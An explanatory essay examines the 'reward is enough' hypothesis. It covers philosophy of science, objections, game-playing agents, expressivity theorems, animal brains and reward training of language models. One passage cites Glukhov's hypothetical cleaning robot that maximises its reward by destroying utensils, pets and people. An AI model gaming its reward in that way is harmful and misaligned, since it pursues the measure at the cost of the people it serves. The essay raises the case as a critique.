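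The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that this undermined any simple rule for rejecting refuted theories. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), he argued that scientists work in long research programmes. Each programme has a "hard core" of ideas that its members agree not to give up, and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they change when a prediction fails.

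Lakatos illustrated this with an imaginary planet that strays from the path Newton's laws predict. A follower of Newton suggests that an unseen planet is pulling on it, works out where that planet must be and asks for a bigger telescope. If the telescope finds nothing, he suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding the planet and sends a satellite to detect the cloud. If the satellite finds no cloud, he questions its instruments. He never lets a failure count against Newton, yet Lakatos regards him as a good scientist, because each of his explanations is a new prediction that somebody can check.

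Real scientists have been right to be this stubborn. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at 35.5, was a counterexample, and Prout's followers insisted that the samples must be impure. Decades of purification did not change the figure. In the early twentieth century, physicists discovered that atoms of one element can differ in weight while behaving identically in every chemical reaction. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two such kinds of atom, and 35.5 is their average weight. Prout's followers were right that the samples were mixtures, but no chemical method could have separated them.

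Lakatos called a research programme progressive if each new version predicts more than the one before and at least some of the new predictions come true. Otherwise, he called it degenerating. His favourite example of a progressive programme was Newton's theory, which allowed Edmond Halley to predict when and where a comet would return. He considered Marxism degenerating because, he said, its supporters explained each failed prediction only after the event. Predictions need to be surprising because, as the table above shows, a prediction that every rival also makes gives a theory very little support. Lakatos later accepted that a known fact can also count as support, provided that nobody designed the core idea to explain it. So ten years of successes don't support a slogan that somebody coined to summarise them.

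On this view, "scale is enough" might be a respectable hard core. When a model fails, researchers who accept it look for a shortage of data or computation before designing a special module for the task. Suppose a model is bad at planning. One defender says that its training data contained too few long plans, and predicts that ten times as many will halve its errors and also improve its scheduling, which nobody has trained it to do. Another defender says only that the model was too small. Both have protected the core idea, but only the first has added a prediction that could fail. Popper similarly allowed a new assumption to rescue a theory only if it made the theory easier to test.

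A programme can also degenerate when its defenders change what its words mean. Lakatos describes how followers of Descartes, who believed that all motion comes from things pushing on one another, redescribed Newton's gravity as a kind of push. He called such a translation "a mere linguistic exercise" when it led to no new facts. A defender of scale does the same thing if they redescribe each new method as a form of scaling after it succeeds.

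Popper's followers object to the idea of a protected core. Sepetyi, in *Popper's and Lakatos's philosophies of science*, considers it unacceptable from Popper's standpoint for scientists to decide to make an idea irrefutable. But Popper and Lakatos were closer than that suggests. Popper admitted in 1940 that scientists need to stick to a theory for as long as possible, or they would never find out what it can do.

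A more serious difficulty is that a degenerating programme can recover. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working with Lakatos, judged that the attempt to explain IQ differences between groups by their environments was degenerating. Thirteen years later James Flynn reported huge rises in IQ from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead. Lakatos allowed scientists to stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted its failures. His friend Paul Feyerabend replied that a standard that never requires anyone to stop is hardly different from no standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the problem as still open.

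Lakatos's argument therefore justifies working on an idea, but gives much less support to announcing that it is true. A progressive record is a good reason to keep building larger models, but most of its successes came from the core and its changing belt together, and the belt contains the other ingredients. Lakatos also thought that a programme should normally give way only to a better one, so a critic who believes that intelligence needs something besides scale should be able to fill in the template too, with a method, a budget and a date.

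## Does the argument for "reward is enough" prove too much?

Silver and colleagues set no budget or deadline for reaching general intelligence through reward, so we can't refute their claim by waiting for a date to pass. But they do give an argument for it, and we can ask what else that argument would prove.

### One goal, many abilities

The argument has two premises. The natural world is so complex that an animal needs many sophisticated abilities to succeed in it, and success means collecting as much reward as possible. Any behaviour that maximises reward must therefore show whatever abilities the environment demands, so pursuing one simple reward in a rich environment can produce them all. This is an argument from demand, which has the form "doing X well in a rich world demands many abilities, so aiming at X is enough to produce them".

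In the squirrel example, the only reward is relief from hunger, and the difficulty comes from the squirrel's surroundings. Nuts vary in size and shape. They lie on soil, among leaves or out on branches, in wind, rain and snow, and the squirrel has to keep collecting them as it ages or gets injured. "Reward is enough" adds that the choice of reward may hardly matter, because a squirrel that maximised its survival time or number of offspring would also have to see, move about and handle things.

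Nobody would choose the pebble collector's reward in order to produce intelligence. The agent receives +1 each time it collects a round pebble. At first it only needs to recognise round pebbles, pick them up and find its way to a beach. It could collect more if it knew how tides move pebbles, used vehicles and persuaded people to help. Eventually it might quarry rock to make its own pebbles, or found a company to do so.

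That still doesn't explain how pursuing one goal could require general intelligence, which "Reward is enough" defines as the ability to flexibly achieve a variety of goals. The paper's answer is that a single goal can require many subgoals. An animal that only wants to eat will have to forage, fight and flee, and if its life is varied enough, managing all of this may take general intelligence.

Researchers have since proved that success requires at least one ability under certain conditions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if it performs close enough to the best possible on a sufficiently diverse set of simple tasks. In the proof, an observer gives the agent different goals and works out from its choices how the environment responds to each action. The agent's behaviour must therefore already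 contain that information. This proof assumes that the agent can observe the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes that assumption and also covers less general agents.

So doing well can require an ability that nobody specified. But the theorem assumes an agent that is already good at many different goals, while the pebble collector has only one. The theorem also describes what a competent agent must contain, but not how an agent becomes competent.

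The second premise has the same limitation, because "maximises reward" can mean either getting as much reward as possible or trying to. An agent that does collect as many pebbles as possible must have every ability this takes, just as anyone who runs a marathon in a little over two hours must be extremely fit. But an agent that merely tries to may have none of those abilities, just as wanting to run a fast marathon doesn't make anyone fit. The premise is true of agents that succeed, but the conclusion that a reward can *produce* the abilities is about agents that try.

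### A hypothesis about goals and a conjecture about learners

Silver and colleagues partly allow for this by separating their hypothesis, that intelligence serves to maximise reward, from their conjecture that trial-and-error learners will become generally intelligent in practice. Their hypothesis is easy to confuse with Sutton's older "reward hypothesis", which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats separately. Sutton's hypothesis is that any goal can be represented as maximising a single number, while theirs is about the abilities that come with pursuing such a goal. Someone could agree that avoiding hunger can be represented this way but deny that it takes much intelligence.

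The newer hypothesis doesn't specify how the agent is built. In the paper's mathematics, the agent is just a function that takes everything it has observed and done so far and returns its next action. When the psychologist Stephen Hanson suggested in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) that the paper should have discussed how an agent builds a model of the world, Sutton replied that it couldn't, because reward is enough "for the problem" but "not for the solution". The paper draws the same distinction in a footnote, using the example of "mountain climbing", which can mean the problem of getting up a peak or the ropes and pitons that climbers use. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises the whole field for a similar imbalance, because it concentrates on models of environments rather than of agents.

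The argument for "reward is enough" is that if an agent can keep adjusting its behaviour to get more reward, it must eventually develop any ability that its environment repeatedly requires.

"Reward is enough" requires intermediate feedback, as well as undiscovered algorithms, an unknown amount of experience and a suitable environment. The paper says learning over a long life is impossible without such feedback. Suppose the only reward comes from opening a safe with a 20-digit code, and wrong guesses reveal nothing. At one guess per second, an agent would need about three trillion years to try every code, however clever it was.

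Another difficulty is that a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. Silver and colleagues answer that an agent which maximises reward will contain such knowledge whenever it needs it, through evolution in animals and design in machines. In that case, the gazelle's own trial and error was not enough, and an engineer supplied part of the machine's intelligence. Even *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which supports the reward view and calls it "extremely bold", holds that a human-like agent needs a minimal set of components that are either built in or learned.

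These conditions make the conjecture more believable, but they also make it harder to refute, as does the word "sufficiently". The hypothesis is even harder to refute because it doesn't predict that any particular agent will succeed.

### Replacing reward with its rivals

The substitution test is easy to start because Silver and colleagues themselves list several alternatives to reward and give a reason for rejecting each.

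| Replacement for reward | What the claim becomes | The authors' objection |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Maximising reproductive success is enough | Reproduction is only one possible reward, and mutation is only one way to pursue it |
| Prediction | Predicting observations is enough | Prediction gives no principle for choosing actions |
| Free energy | Minimising surprise is enough | The resulting intelligence can't be pointed at a wide range of goals |
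| Optimisation | Maximising some quantity is enough | This doesn't specify how an agent interacts with its environment |

The objection to replacing reward with evolution is that evolution is a special case of reward, not that the replacement fails. Cotton (2023), in *Reward is Enough for Collective Artificial Intelligence*, an essay first posted in 2021, writes that "Reward is enough" "sails dangerously close" to Darwin and asks, "Is evolution enough?" He reports its authors' attempt to distinguish the two and comments only, "Okay."

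The comparison with Darwin helps the hypothesis in one way, because natural selection is a case in which a simple goal led to human intelligence. Sutton used it as an example in his conversation with Hanson. The comparison also shows why the hypothesis can be informative without being a recipe. We learn something about eyes when we learn that they exist because they helped animals to reproduce. But Darwin's theory also included a mechanism, in which offspring vary, they inherit some of the variations and the useful ones spread. Saying only that reproduction is enough would leave out that mechanism.

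Free energy is harder to absorb into the argument for reward, because its supporters claim that reward is a special case of their own principle. The theory, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, holds that living things act to keep their observations close to what their internal model of the world leads them to expect. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022) describes one form of reinforcement learning as the case where an agent has a very precise preference about a single outcome, called reward, and only vague preferences about everything else. When a squirrel buries a nut, a supporter of the reward theory can say that it is maximising food, and a supporter of free energy can say that it is avoiding the surprise of starvation. Both would expect the squirrel to behave this way, so its behaviour gives no reason to prefer either theory.

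Cotton thinks "Reward is enough" rejects prediction too quickly. A prediction can be about what will follow from an action. For example, a driver can choose between the Lincoln Tunnel in New York and another route if someone predicts how long each will take. Silver and colleagues could answer that the driver also has to want a short journey, and that this is the goal they say prediction lacks. That seems right, but in this example the goal is trivial compared with the difficulty of predicting the journey times. Sutton himself told Hanson that an agent needs a model of the world to get reward. The argument that getting reward in a rich world takes many abilities also works about as well for prediction, since predicting such a world accurately takes many abilities too.

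"Reward is enough" rejects the claim that optimisation is enough because optimisation is generic mathematics that can apply to any quantity and leaves out the interaction between agent and environment. That is a good reason to think "optimisation is enough" has little content. But the paper's own hypothesis leaves out how the agent is constructed, which is at least as large an omission for anyone trying to build one.

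These replacements show that the argument gives reward less of an advantage than the title "Reward is enough" suggests, though they don't show that reward is not enough. Much of the remaining advantage comes from defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, because a theory that specifies a goal will then always look more complete than one that doesn't.

### Why aren't bacteria clever?

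Replacing the outcome weakens the argument more. TechTalks' *Evolution, rewards, and artificial intelligence* (2021) describes the reward hypothesis as scientifically sound if we treat survival as the ultimate reward, because mutation and natural selection have produced every form of life from bacteria to mammals. But if the argument from demand were valid as it stands, bacteria should be intelligent too. For billions of years, natural selection has favoured the bacteria that reproduce best, and they have been extremely successful without developing language, even though they live in the same natural world that supposedly demands perception, planning and social intelligence.

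A defender might say that a bacterium's environment isn't rich. Silver and colleagues count an agent's body as part of its environment, so a bacterium and a squirrel in the same wood have different environments. The bacterium can't see the trees, and its body allows very few actions. This reply is fair, but it makes a suitable body part of a "rich environment", and an engineer would have to provide that body.

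Another reply, which Sutton gave Hanson, is that intelligence comes in degrees. Bacteria can swim towards food by sensing whether its concentration is rising, which we could call a very small amount of intelligence. On this view, reward is enough for *some* intelligence, and the important question is what determines how much. Hanson asked Sutton this, but the conversation turned to the intelligence of cats.

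The most natural reply is that bacteria have too little capacity. "Reward is enough" says that an agent's machinery limits it, for example through its memory or its number of neurons. A bacterium has no neurons, so we shouldn't expect it to plan like a squirrel, however much planning would help it. The second premise then needs an extra condition. A behaviour that gets as much reward *as the agent's capacity allows* will show the demanded abilities only if the agent has the capacity for them.

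Once we add this condition, capacity explains most of the difference between bacteria and humans. Both descended from ancestors that natural selection favoured for reproducing, on the same planet and over the same period. In Mackie's terms, that reward belongs to the causal field, so it can't explain why only humans became generally intelligent. Capacity does differ between them, but it isn't enough by itself either, since a network as large as a human brain but with random connections would do nothing useful. The comparison shows only that reward needs capacity as a background condition, which the slogan leaves out.

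The defender can try to credit reward after all by pointing out that natural selection also built the capacity. Brains evolved because they helped some animals to reproduce. But the same selection left bacteria without brains, probably because a small, simple cell that divides quickly can outnumber a complicated one that divides slowly. This is a problem for the first premise, because a rich environment rewards whatever works, whether or not it is intelligent, and simple methods often work very well.

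Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, makes a similar objection to the paper's other main example, a kitchen robot whose reward is cleanliness. Silver and colleagues write that maximising cleanliness must yield language, so that the robot can predict a mess from conversation, and social intelligence, so that it can encourage children to be tidier. Glukhov replies, "No, it must not," because the robot could instead destroy the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents, and so keep the kitchen clean forever. This robot would need good perception and some planning, but it wouldn't need to talk to anyone, and the argument was that cleanliness demands all the listed abilities. To make the robot learn conversation, its designers would have to rule out the easier solutions, and Glukhov points out that this brings their own intelligence into the process.

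Silver and colleagues could insist that "maximise" means getting the greatest possible reward. No bacterium comes close to that, since a species that could settle other planets would have far more descendants. This reading makes the argument much stronger for an unlimited agent, because only something very intelligent could do everything that would increase its reward. But nobody can build an unlimited agent, and "Reward is enough" deliberately describes a limited one, so the paper needs to specify how much capacity is enough.

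An agent also starts with more than capacity. The data scientist Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, observes that a mouse thrown into a cave doesn't learn to fly and navigate by sonar like a bat. He argues that reward can only select from behaviour that already occurs, and that in a machine the programmers supply the possible actions. This goes a little too far, because simple actions can combine into new behaviour, as when someone writes a novel using a keyboard with about a hundred keys. But a learner that presses keys at random will never produce a novel to reward, so something besides the reward has to make promising attempts likely.

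### Is the claim circular?

Roitblat's main objection is that the paper's argument is circular. He reduces it to three propositions: maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and success in achieving goals is measured by how much reward the agent gets. Together they imply that maximising reward is enough to make an agent good at maximising reward. He compares this to the explanation in Molière's play that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. He also offers a parody in which accumulating money is enough to make a person wealthy, because being wealthy means having accumulated a lot of money.

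Sutton gave this charge some support when he told Hanson that anything with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) includes reward optimisation among six candidate definitions of intelligence. Under that definition, "reward is enough for intelligence" is true but uninformative.

"Reward is enough" addresses a closely related problem. It says that, in principle, a reward designed for the purpose can encode any behaviour. If we reward a system for producing grammatical sentences, maximising that reward means producing grammatical sentences. "Reward is enough for grammar" would then be no more informative than "reward is enough for juggling", since we could reward juggling instead. The paper sets this trivial version aside and proposes what it calls a much stronger hypothesis, that abilities will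 arise from rewards nobody chose with those abilities in mind.

This is also the best answer to Roitblat. The pebble collector is rewarded only for pebbles, so it could turn out to collect them superbly without understanding persuasion, tides or companies. In the same way, "the desire for money is enough to make people learn foreign languages" is not circular, even if "accumulating money is enough to make people wealthy" is. Silver and colleagues can also point to AlphaZero, which received reward only for the results of games and discovered new opening sequences. The argument is circular if "intelligence" just means success in getting reward, but not if the claim is about perception, language or another ability that we can recognise without knowing the agent's reward.

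Roitblat's second complaint, that explanations based on reward are too easy to invent afterwards, is harder to answer. He compares them to the view of Voltaire's Dr Pangloss that noses exist to hold up spectacles. Whether a squirrel bluffs or not, one can explain its behaviour by saying that the environment did or didn't demand bluffing.

Another of his examples suggests how to avoid this problem. Some scholars explained Aztec human sacrifice as a solution to a shortage of meat. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin objected that only certain privileged people, who already had enough food, ate the victims, and that they ate only some parts. A society short of meat would have wasted less and fed more people. The explanation was bad but not empty, because it implied something that turned out to be false.

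The reward hypothesis could be tested in the same way if its supporters worked out which abilities an environment requires before looking at the animal. For example, they could predict that squirrels will bluff about their hiding places for nuts only where theft is common. The paper makes no such predictions. In most of its examples, an agent "must presumably" have some ability, or "may need" it.

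### What the paper rules out

Slides for *Reinforcement learning (COMP-579)*, an early 2025 course at McGill University, present the ideas of Silver and colleagues under the heading "Reward is Enough" and add a less dramatic alternative, "Maybe better: Interaction + Goals are enough". Doina Precup, one of the paper's four authors, taught the course with Isabeau Prémont-Schwarz. The slides don't name the lecturer, so it's unclear whether the suggestion is hers. It resembles her lecture *Thoughts on Reinforcement Learning for AI* (Precup, 2022), which describes reinforcement learning as learning by interaction and the maximising of long-term reward as a way to formulate goals.

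The new wording is better because it names a background condition that the original leaves out. It also makes clearer that the authors reject learning from a fixed collection of data. They argue that a large set of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show anyone how to build a nut harvester, whereas an agent that acts for itself can try things that no squirrel has done. But the slides still describe the natural world as the obvious example of a rich enough environment, and state that most environments in reinforcement learning research are "definitely NOT rich enough". So a rich environment has to be added to "interaction and goals", and the agent's capacity would have to be added too.

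The most important idea the paper rules out is that each ability needs its own objective. Researchers have often divided intelligence into separate problems, treating language as a combination of tasks such as parsing sentences and detecting sentiment, perception as recognising and outlining objects, and social intelligence as finding the equilibrium of a game. Silver and colleagues think that one goal can replace all of these. It would explain why an ability exists, since telling crocodiles from logs matters to an animal that could be eaten, and how abilities fit together, since they all serve the same end. This claim is substantial and could be false. There would be evidence against it if capable agents kept failing to acquire some useful ability until somebody gave them a separate objective for it. The claim also implies that an agent doesn't need several rewards, which *Scalar reward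 is not enough* (2021) disputes.

*Reward Is Not Enough*, an essay with almost the same title as Glukhov's, uses songbirds to argue that one reward can't do everything. A young bird needs a reward for sounding good, or it won't learn which notes to sing. But if that reward also decides how the bird spends its time, a bad singer will find practice unpleasant and give up, although it needs practice most. To keep it practising, the reward for practising should be higher when the song is worse. Rewarding improvement doesn't solve the problem, because a bird that improves very slowly would still get little reward for practice it badly needs.

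"Reward is enough" can accommodate this case because it allows an agent's internal reward to differ from the goal that the reward serves. A bird could have one internal signal for singing and another for practising, both of which exist because they help it to reproduce. This preserves the hypothesis about goals, but it is less helpful to a laboratory, which would still have to discover the separate signals. A defender could reply that two signals are only a shortcut for a small brain, and that a more capable learner would work out that practice is useful in the long run. In that case, whether one reward is enough depends on how capable the learner already is.

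## What evidence bears on whether reward is enough?

Studies of games, mathematics, animal brains and language models provide evidence about how much a single reward can do. They bear on different readings of the claim that reward is enough, so a strong result in one area may not be evidence for or against another reading.

### What AlphaZero learned and what it was given

The best evidence for reward comes from board games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without studying human games. After four hours of training, it played chess better than Stockfish, a champion program that people had refined for years. Once fully trained, it won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. It also won 90 of 100 shogi games against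 the champion program Elmo.

AlphaZero has a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's final result. Before each move, a search uses the network to play out promising continuations, and it usually finds a better move than the one the network rated most probable. Training then moves the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimate closer to the game's actual result. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

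A supporter of prediction could also claim this success, because the network learns by reducing its prediction errors. But its predictions include reward. If it had learned to predict the number of moves in a game instead, the same search would have produced a player good at prolonging or shortening games, not at winning them. Replacing "reward" with something else therefore changes the result here, whereas it doesn't in the general argument for reward.

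AlphaZero also supports the view that one goal explains many abilities. It received reward only for the results of games, with no separate objective for openings, defence or endgames. Yet during training it found and often played each of the twelve most popular human openings.

AlphaZero had a lot of help. The rules it was given specified which moves were legal, what position each move would lead to and who had won, so it could try out moves in simulation. Its search program was ready-made. Self-play gave it an opponent of exactly its own strength, whereas a beginner who played only Stockfish would lose every game and learn almost nothing from the reward. The four-hour figure also understates how much it practised, because 5,000 specialised chips were generating games. The full training run used 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or almost 2.9 billion positions.

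In TechTalks, Roitblat makes this his main objection to AlphaZero. The program never had to discover that it was playing a game, that players take turns, or that it couldn't pile up the stones or throw the board on the floor. Its designers had already reduced the problem to choosing a branch of a tree. He argues that reward is enough only if it works without these constraints, and he sees no evidence that AlphaZero could learn even Monopoly.

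The help AlphaZero got from its designers is a good reason not to call it a blank slate, but that help was fairly general. The designers supplied no chess strategy, and they used the same network design and nearly all the same settings for three different games. However, they trained a separate copy for each game, so no single copy could play all three.

MuZero, which DeepMind presented in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), needs less help from its designers than AlphaZero did. AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out where a move would lead, whereas MuZero learns its own model of what follows from each action and searches with that. It matched AlphaZero's superhuman performance in chess, shogi and Go. It also set a new record across a collection of Atari video games, which it played from images of the screen and most of which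 have no opponent who takes turns. These results answer Roitblat's complaint about the rules and much of his complaint about board games. But MuZero still uses AlphaZero's kind of search, and its designers still chose its possible actions and gave it environments with a clear score that it could replay millions of times.

Neither program needed general intelligence, so neither is much evidence about it. A program can play chess better than any human without language or social skills. We should expect this if the argument for reward is right, because chess isn't a rich environment. The games show that known methods can turn reward into superhuman skill when the environment is narrow and practice is easy to get. They don't show whether the same thing happens in a rich environment, which is also part of the conjecture.

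### A task that no simple reward can express

Another kind of evidence concerns which goals a reward can express. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* explains why this matters. Suppose that every goal amounts to maximising some reward, as Sutton proposed, and that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as the AI pioneer John McCarthy defined it. Then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. This argument fails if some goals do not amount to maximising a reward.

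*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that there are goals that no Markov reward can express. Markov rewards, the usual kind, depend only on the current situation and action. Two of the paper's seven authors, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh, also co-wrote "Reward is enough".

Their central example needs only two situations and two actions. An agent alternates between two rooms, so it visits both equally often whatever it does. Each room has a red button and a green button. The designer wants the agent to press a different colour in each room, but doesn't mind which colour it presses in which room. In the left room, pressing red earns a reward of *a* and pressing green earns *b*. In the right room, red earns *c* and green earns *d*.

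| Left room | Right room | Acceptable? | Reward per round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Green | Yes | a + d |
| Green | Red | Yes | b + c |
| Red | Red | No | a + c |
| Green | Green | No | b + d |

The two acceptable policies earn a + b + c + d between them, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If the designer chooses numbers that make both acceptable policies optimal, each earns the highest possible amount, M, so the unacceptable policies must also earn 2M between them. Neither can earn more than M, so each earns exactly M and is optimal too. An agent that maximises this reward might press red in both rooms forever. Requiring only that each acceptable policy earn more than each unacceptable one doesn't help either, because the two pairs have equal totals.

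The designer can solve this problem by making the reward depend on past actions, giving the agent +1 whenever it presses a different colour from last time. Abel and colleagues excluded such rewards, partly because the number of possible histories grows so fast that a reward based on them would be hard to learn from. But "Reward is enough" counts everything outside the decision-maker as its environment, and that could include a light showing which button the agent pressed last. The theorem therefore limits what rewards can express when the environment's current state doesn't record the relevant facts, and a designer can often add that information.

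The task "always walk in the same direction, whichever direction you choose" raises the same problem as the button puzzles. When Abel and colleagues picked random sets of acceptable policies in small artificial environments, they almost always found some sets that no Markov reward could express, and the share of such sets grew when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them, which is a problem for anyone who wants to write one reward for an agent that will work in many places. However, they found efficient procedures that construct a reward whenever one exists.

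*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* treats a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over them. It proves that a Markov reward can represent the goal if and only if the preferences obey five axioms.

The first four come from the standard theory of rational choice. A person must be able to compare any two options, even if only to judge them equally good, and their preferences must not be circular. Anyone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate. And if the apple is best and the chocolate worst, some gamble between those two must be exactly as good as the banana.

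The fifth axiom, which is new, allows an earlier step to make later differences matter less, but not to reverse them. The button task breaks this rule because pressing red in the left room makes green better in the right room, and pressing green makes red better. If preferences obey only the first four axioms, a reward still exists, but calculating it may require remembering everything that has happened.

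Some sensible goals break the earlier axioms too. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while keeping average energy use at or below 10 units a trip. Plan A earns $5 and uses 10 units, plan B earns $10 and uses 11, and plan C earns nothing and uses 8. The company prefers A to B, because B breaks the limit. But if it mixes each plan half and half with C, B's mixture earns $5 and uses 9.5 units, while A's earns $2.50 and uses 9. The company now prefers B's mixture, which violates the axiom about coin tosses. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* adds that a reward can't represent goals we can't compare or trade off, which is how some philosophers see justice and mercy. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) works out exactly when a Markov reward can express several common kinds of task, including those with more than one objective and those that involve attitudes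 to risk.

### Should a reward be a list of numbers?

Peter Vamplew and his co-authors conclude in *Scalar reward is not enough* that an agent should receive separate rewards for different objectives, such as speed and safety. *Reward is enough* says that a single number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and his co-authors reply that weighting can rule out some good compromises between objectives.

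For example, suppose a delivery robot has three policies. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, another scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and a third scores 4 for both. Many people would choose the third. But if speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the policies' total scores are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. At least one of the first two always scores 5 or more, so no weights select the third. A rule such as "safety first, with speed only to break ties" can be impossible to express as a single number.

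Separate rewards also help when priorities change. An agent that has tracked speed and safety separately can quickly switch to a more cautious policy, whereas one that has seen only the combined score must relearn which actions are safe. The paper also points out that a single reward is a list of length one, so an agent built for lists can handle single rewards, but not the other way round.

These are good reasons for an engineer to use several rewards, but weaker reasons to think that one reward can't produce intelligence, because a reward can do that without expressing every goal. The pebble collector would need only one goal, which is easy to express. If collecting pebbles in a rich world did demand planning and persuasion, it wouldn't matter that no Markov reward could describe the task with the buttons, because an intelligent collector could still press them correctly if somebody offered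 it pebbles for doing so.

The paper accepts part of this reply. It agrees that a single reward is enough for acquiring knowledge, for imitation and for some use of language, and that an agent with one reward might construct several internal ones. But the agent would then have to change its own internal structure, and the paper describes designing the separate rewards directly as more practical. Its disagreement with "Reward is enough" is therefore mostly about how to build the agent. The theorems are about whether designers can express what they want as a reward. They set limits on Sutton's hypothesis about goals, but provide very little evidence about which abilities an agent will acquire from a given reward.

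### One goal for evolution, several for the brain

Animal brains can support either side, depending on what we count as the reward. Natural selection produced human intelligence by favouring reproduction. But a squirrel feels hunger, thirst, pain and fear, which respond to different things, and it receives no signal for how many grandchildren it will have. *Scalar reward is not enough* notes that even a craving for salt depends on separate signals from the tongue, the gut and the concentration of the blood.

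The same paper argues that dopamine, a chemical that brain cells release when something turns out better than expected, signals the surprise and is not itself the single reward, since a reward that an animal fully expects releases none. Some brain regions seem to compare different goods on a common scale, but the scale changes with the animal's needs, so that water is worth more to a thirsty animal. A value that depends on thirst is still mathematically a single number, as a defender of the claim that reward is enough can point out. But evolution had to build in the rule for calculating that number, and the rule contains much of what the animal needs to know.

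A songbird has to practise most when it sings worst. One part of its brain controls its muscles while it sings, and another determines whether it practises or looks for food. Evolution seems to have given the two parts different signals, so a bad song can discourage the wrong notes and still encourage practice.

An example clarifies the reply that a special signal is only a shortcut for a small brain. Suppose a bird with a much larger brain sings for a minute and earns 1 unit of reward, then sings for another minute and earns 2. It might have earned more than three units by looking for food. But if it has learned from other activities that such improvements often continue, it has a reason to keep singing to find out how high the reward can go, even without a special signal.

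This bird is plausible, but it already has some of the abilities that reward was supposed to produce. It can generalise from one activity to another and give up reward now for information that may bring more reward later. An ordinary young bird has to learn its song before it could work all this out, if it ever could. The reply therefore defends the claim that reward is enough in principle, but makes intelligence look harder to produce through reward.

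Perception raises a further difficulty, because an animal can improve its reward by misunderstanding the world. Suppose someone on a camping trip wakes up to see a huge spider running towards them, and a signal then adjusts their whole brain to make such a fright less likely. They might learn to close the tent, but they might also learn not to recognise spiders, which would prevent the fright just as well. A defender can reply that people who don't notice spiders will eventually get bitten, so reward would correct the mistake. But bites are rare and come late, whereas a system that learns to predict what it will see next is corrected all the time. Brains appear to use both kinds of learning.

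If "reward" means reproductive success, brains show that reward can produce general intelligence, but the only method an engineer can take from this is to repeat evolution. If it means a signal that an animal receives during its life, brains are evidence that natural intelligence did not come from one such signal alone. A machine might still need only one signal, just as aeroplanes can fly without flapping their wings as birds do.

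### Do language models learn new abilities from reward?

Since 2025 the most active dispute about reward has concerned language models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how a model, R1-Zero, learned to reason through reward, without any examples of human reasoning written for the purpose. DeepSeek gave a pretrained model problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and a simple program rewarded it for correct final answers and for following the required format. During training, its accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had not rewarded either habit.

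For each question, the model writes 16 answers. The training method scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are correct, ignoring the reward for format, each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question, so reward can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally.

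Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Under their measure, pass@k, a model attempts each problem k times, and the problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt (pass@1), but has a 92% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts. Comparing scores at small and large k can therefore help distinguish how reliably a model solves problems from how many it can solve at all.

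| | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem 1 | 2% | 90% |
| Success rate on problem 2 | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 2% | 45% |
| Average pass@128 | 92% | 50% |

Training has made this model far more useful in a single attempt, but the model can no longer solve the second problem at all.

Yue and colleagues found roughly that pattern. With one attempt, the reward-trained models did better than the base models, which are the same models before that training. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts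 fell.

A model can reason badly and still reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read the answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one answer was correctly reasoned. The pattern was the same for programs, which are very hard to get right by luck because they must pass a series of tests. The base model also gave high probabilities to the answers that the trained model wrote, which suggests that it could have written them itself, but this evidence is weaker because the comparison used only two problems.

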